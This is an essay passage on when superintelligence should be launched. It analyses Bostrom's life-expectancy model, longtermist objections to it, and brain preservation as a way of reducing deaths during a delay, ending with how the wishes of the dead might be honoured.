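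Under the plan to gather resources first, AI systems could still develop medicines in the first few decades and leave everything else undecided, so nobody would have to wait until 2500 for treatment. Many people alive today might then live through the whole deliberation. The deaths that are hardest to prevent are those that come before the medicine exists. Their number depends on how soon people build AI that can develop the medicine, and on whether they tell their systems to spend resources on hospitals as well as factories. Protecting a forest would lead to more deaths only if it slowed this work, and drug trials need very little land.

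### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In his paper, Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence if the only aim is to benefit those who already exist. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If they launch it now, it kills everyone with probability x. If it doesn't, it gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which works out at 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

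(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

so it does so for any x below about 97%. If the medicine adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

People could also launch later, after more work on safety. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p the risk of killing everyone today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Life expectancy is highest if people wait

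t = (1/r) · ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or launch at once if this is negative. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
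| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people value each year of life 3% less than the year before. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should launch at once. If they also dislike gambling with their lives, the best wait goes back up to about a year.

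He also expects safety work to go fastest just after a system has been built, because researchers can then test the system itself. So he favours building it quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full use.

People would disagree about the timing even if they all accepted the model, because a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades and someone with terminal cancer can't. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best wait, since the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain and less to lose. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military projects or becoming permanent.

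### What one year costs

Suppose that only people now alive count, that their lives count equally, and that superintelligence launched today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. If the launch is delayed by a year, 57 million people die whom medicine could have saved. There was a 20% chance that the AI would have killed them anyway, so the expected loss is 46 million lives. Each percentage point cut from the risk saves an expected 83 million lives. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.55 percentage points (46/83).

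| Risk today | Cut that justifies a year's delay | As a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.65 points | 13% |
| 20% | 0.55 points | 2.8% |
| 50% | 0.34 points | 0.7% |

If the medicine would add only 20 years to each life and the risk is 20%, reducing that risk by about 0.2 percentage points is enough to justify the delay, because those who die during the delay lose much less.

Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its death rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people, or 207 million, die in the first year, more than three times the real number. He chose that rate to match an average of 40 remaining years, but the world's population is young, so most of the deaths will come later. If his formula uses today's real rate of 0.76%, the best wait is about 11 years instead of eight months when the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The true best wait is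 somewhat shorter, because the death rate will rise as people alive today grow older. Still, the case for hurrying is much weaker than his table suggests, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

Supporters of speed accept some delays. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* accepts that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one point. The calculation above is consistent with both judgements, since a decade's delay would need to cut the risk by more than five points to be worthwhile. But many possible delays fall between those two cases, and people who differ about how fast safety work reduces the risk will draw opposite conclusions about them from the same death figures.

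### People who aren't born yet

A catastrophe would also prevent every later life. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom studying only existing people, and notes that the analysis leaves out preferences such as Haggstrom's own concern for future generations. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

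If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years, with births at today's rate of 132 million a year, a catastrophe would take about 140 billion present and future lives instead of 8.3 billion. The reduction in catastrophe risk needed to justify a year's delay would then fall from 0.55 percentage points to about 0.03. If people would go on to settle other star systems, the arithmetic in "Astronomical Waste" lowers it to about a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

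That last figure assumes that nothing else will wipe out humanity during the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the other dangers people face before the launch. If war and engineered diseases have a one-in-2,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove that danger, a year's delay has to cut a 20% risk from AI by about 0.04 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is still less than a tenth of the cut needed when only present people count. Binder found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher one.

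*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* offers a different reply. An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, but AI systems that killed everyone might build a civilisation and spread to other stars. The long future would still happen, and the loss would be eight billion people. This reply depends on the AI systems having lives worth living, and nobody knows whether they would. It also has little appeal for anyone who wants human languages or living forests to continue, since the AI civilisation might keep neither.

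The essay also argues that aeroplanes and anaesthetics became safe through use rather than through long pauses. That is a good reason to test AI systems in the world while their mistakes are survivable. But engineers were still alive to learn from plane crashes, and no one would be left to learn from an AI failure that killed everyone.

A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that Bostrom's reasoning would have told every earlier generation to risk humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Replying to a different reader, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse a view on which only existing people count, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. Someone who gives some weight to both that view and future people will want a cut between a few hundredths of a point and 0.55 points.

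### Fixing a brain in place

The choice might be less stark if the dying could be preserved well enough for later doctors to revive them, because fewer people would then die for good while waiting. Christiano thought that storing people for later revival would be workable, but that most people would be unhappy with a world where it was necessary.

A few organisations already store the dead at very low temperatures, a practice called cryonics. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* describes how Alcor, an American organisation, does it. Members often pay through life insurance, and interest on the money covers the refrigeration. When a member dies, a team keeps the blood moving, cools the body and replaces the blood with a clear solution. Chemicals called cryoprotectants then protect the tissue by preventing ice from forming.

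In *Less Dead* (Song, 2026), Aurelia Song argues that cryoprotectants alone crush neurons by drawing water out of them, and that the brain is already damaged when a team arrives hours after a death. She runs Nectome, a company that sells a different method. Nectome first pumps in a fixative, which links proteins together and holds them in place, then adds cryoprotectants and stores the whole body at −32 °C.

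The evidence that this keeps fine structure comes from animals. In 2018 the method won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation, which examined synapses, the connections between neurons, in many regions of a pig's brain. Song shows a picture of a section of a rat's brain that her team preserved five minutes after death and kept at 60 °C for about 12 hours. She reports that every synapse in the picture can still be traced to its neurons. In March 2026 Nectome published experiments on pigs under conditions like those of a planned human death, but it had not yet started preserving people.

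These results are good evidence that the method preserves the wiring of a healthy animal's brain, but not that anyone could wake up afterwards. The fixative that holds the proteins in place also stops them working, so warming the brain would not revive it. Future doctors would have to repair it almost molecule by molecule, or scan it and build an emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to think and remember as the person did.

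### Forty per cent

An emulation could remember a person's life only if the preserved structure contained their memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists on this question and published the results in 2025. *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* reports that 70.5% agreed that long-term memories are stored mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The neuroscientists had no clear consensus on which physical features matter or how small those features are.

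The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could in theory create an emulation from a preserved brain, which is high for an idea that many people associate with science fiction. But specialists in memory have no special knowledge of what technology will exist in 2500, and the question was about what is possible in principle, not whether anyone will do it. Kendziorra also works for a foundation that promotes preservation, though that doesn't affect how the respondents answered. In October 2025, researchers asked 334 American doctors similar questions, epocrates reports. The doctors' typical estimate of the chance that a well-preserved patient could ever be revived was 25%.

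Experiments may soon provide better evidence than opinions. In *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, Middlebrooks (2025) asked five experts what prevents researchers from reading even one substantial memory from a map of an animal's brain, which nobody has done yet. The company Eon Systems has connected a simulation of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body, but Song, who advises Eon, calls this only a "partial upload". The simulated neurons are very simple, and the program roughly infers which way the brain is directing the body to move, then generates the movement itself. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

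Even an uncertain method of preserving people for later revival would weaken the case for hurrying. Suppose that everyone who died before the launch had a 40% chance of revival if it succeeded, and that a catastrophe would destroy the preserved people along with everyone else. In Bostrom's original model, with a 20% risk of catastrophe that falls by 10% a year, the best wait would then rise from eight months to a little over five years. At present, though, hardly anyone who dies has such a chance.

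### A hundred thousand dollars and twelve minutes

Nectome's procedure has to start within 12 minutes of death, so the company accepts only people who plan ahead, travel to its centre and use medical aid in dying, which is illegal in most of the world. The procedure can't help someone who dies in a car crash or a war, and it can't restore what dementia has already destroyed. A patient may also have to give up some of their remaining time for a revival that may never happen.

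A reader of *Less Dead* put the price of a full preservation at $100,000. At that price, preserving everyone who dies would cost $6.3 trillion a year, roughly a twentieth of world output. Preservation would probably become much cheaper at that scale, but until then it would mostly save people who are already rich. Bostrom's argument for speed gives most weight to people who aren't rich.

Someone would also have to keep the bodies safe for centuries and then decide to revive them. In the 1970s, bodies thawed in a cemetery vault in Chatsworth, California, after the cryonics organisation storing them ran short of money. *Questioning assumptions* suggests that investing $200 today might eventually pay for a revival. At 2% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $2.4 million by 2500, but at 1% to only $22,000. Neither sum would help if the fund failed or nobody wanted to do the work. A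 stored person would depend less on the goodwill of strangers if an AI system held resources in their name, with instructions to revive them.

Even a successful revival might not bring back the same person. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* argues that a person is a pattern of information, not a particular piece of matter, so restoring the pattern restores the person. But a computer could run the pattern twice. Both emulations would remember the same childhood, but they would be two people from then on, and it is hard to see how both could be the one who died. Matthes's ring, which splits while you hold it, doesn't raise this problem because a ring has no future experiences to look forward to. A dying man may want to know whether he will wake up, and a perfect copy that comforts his family might not be him.

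Repairing the original brain would avoid some of this doubt, since there would be only one patient, with the same brain throughout. Nectome lets clients rule out methods they don't accept. For example, a client can refuse any scan that destroys the brain, or allow one only after the method has worked for a thousand other people.

### Alice's instructions

Most people who die before the choice is made will have no say in it, though many will have left clear wishes. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper assumed that the dead are not directly included in "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. On that assumption, the wishes of the dead would count only as far as living people cared about them.

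Giving everyone who has ever lived an equal vote would not work well. About 109 billion people have died, so the dead would outvote the living by 13 to one, and many of them thought slavery was acceptable or that heretics should be burned. English law traditionally stopped a will from tying up property for more than about 21 years after the deaths of people alive when it took effect, partly to keep the dead from controlling the living indefinitely.

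People who die during the accumulation period have a stronger claim, because they were promised time to decide. Suppose Alice, in Christiano's example, dies in 2060 while her AI system still holds her resources. If her heirs inherit everything, they will decide how to use it. The system could instead follow her last instructions, but she gave them before finishing the reflection that the plan was meant to allow. Or it could study her letters and recordings and predict what she would have concluded. Nobody could check the prediction, and the method would work worst for people who left few records, such as the man at Tanaru, who left no words.

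A person's wishes are a better guide when they concern that person's own life and the things closest to it. Alice knew better than anyone whether she wanted to be revived, or wanted the wood where she met her husband to stay standing, and centuries of debate among other people are unlikely to prove her wrong. She had much less authority over how people in 2500 should live. Leaving the forest at Tanaru standing would respect at least part of its last inhabitant's wish to be left alone, although he can no longer benefit.

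AI systems could ask people now which places, languages and possessions they most want to last, and update the answers as people change their minds. The answers would conflict, since one villager might want to keep a wood where another wants to build. Because she couldn't negotiate after her death, the first villager could name someone she trusts to bargain for her, and say in advance what she would give up to keep the wood.
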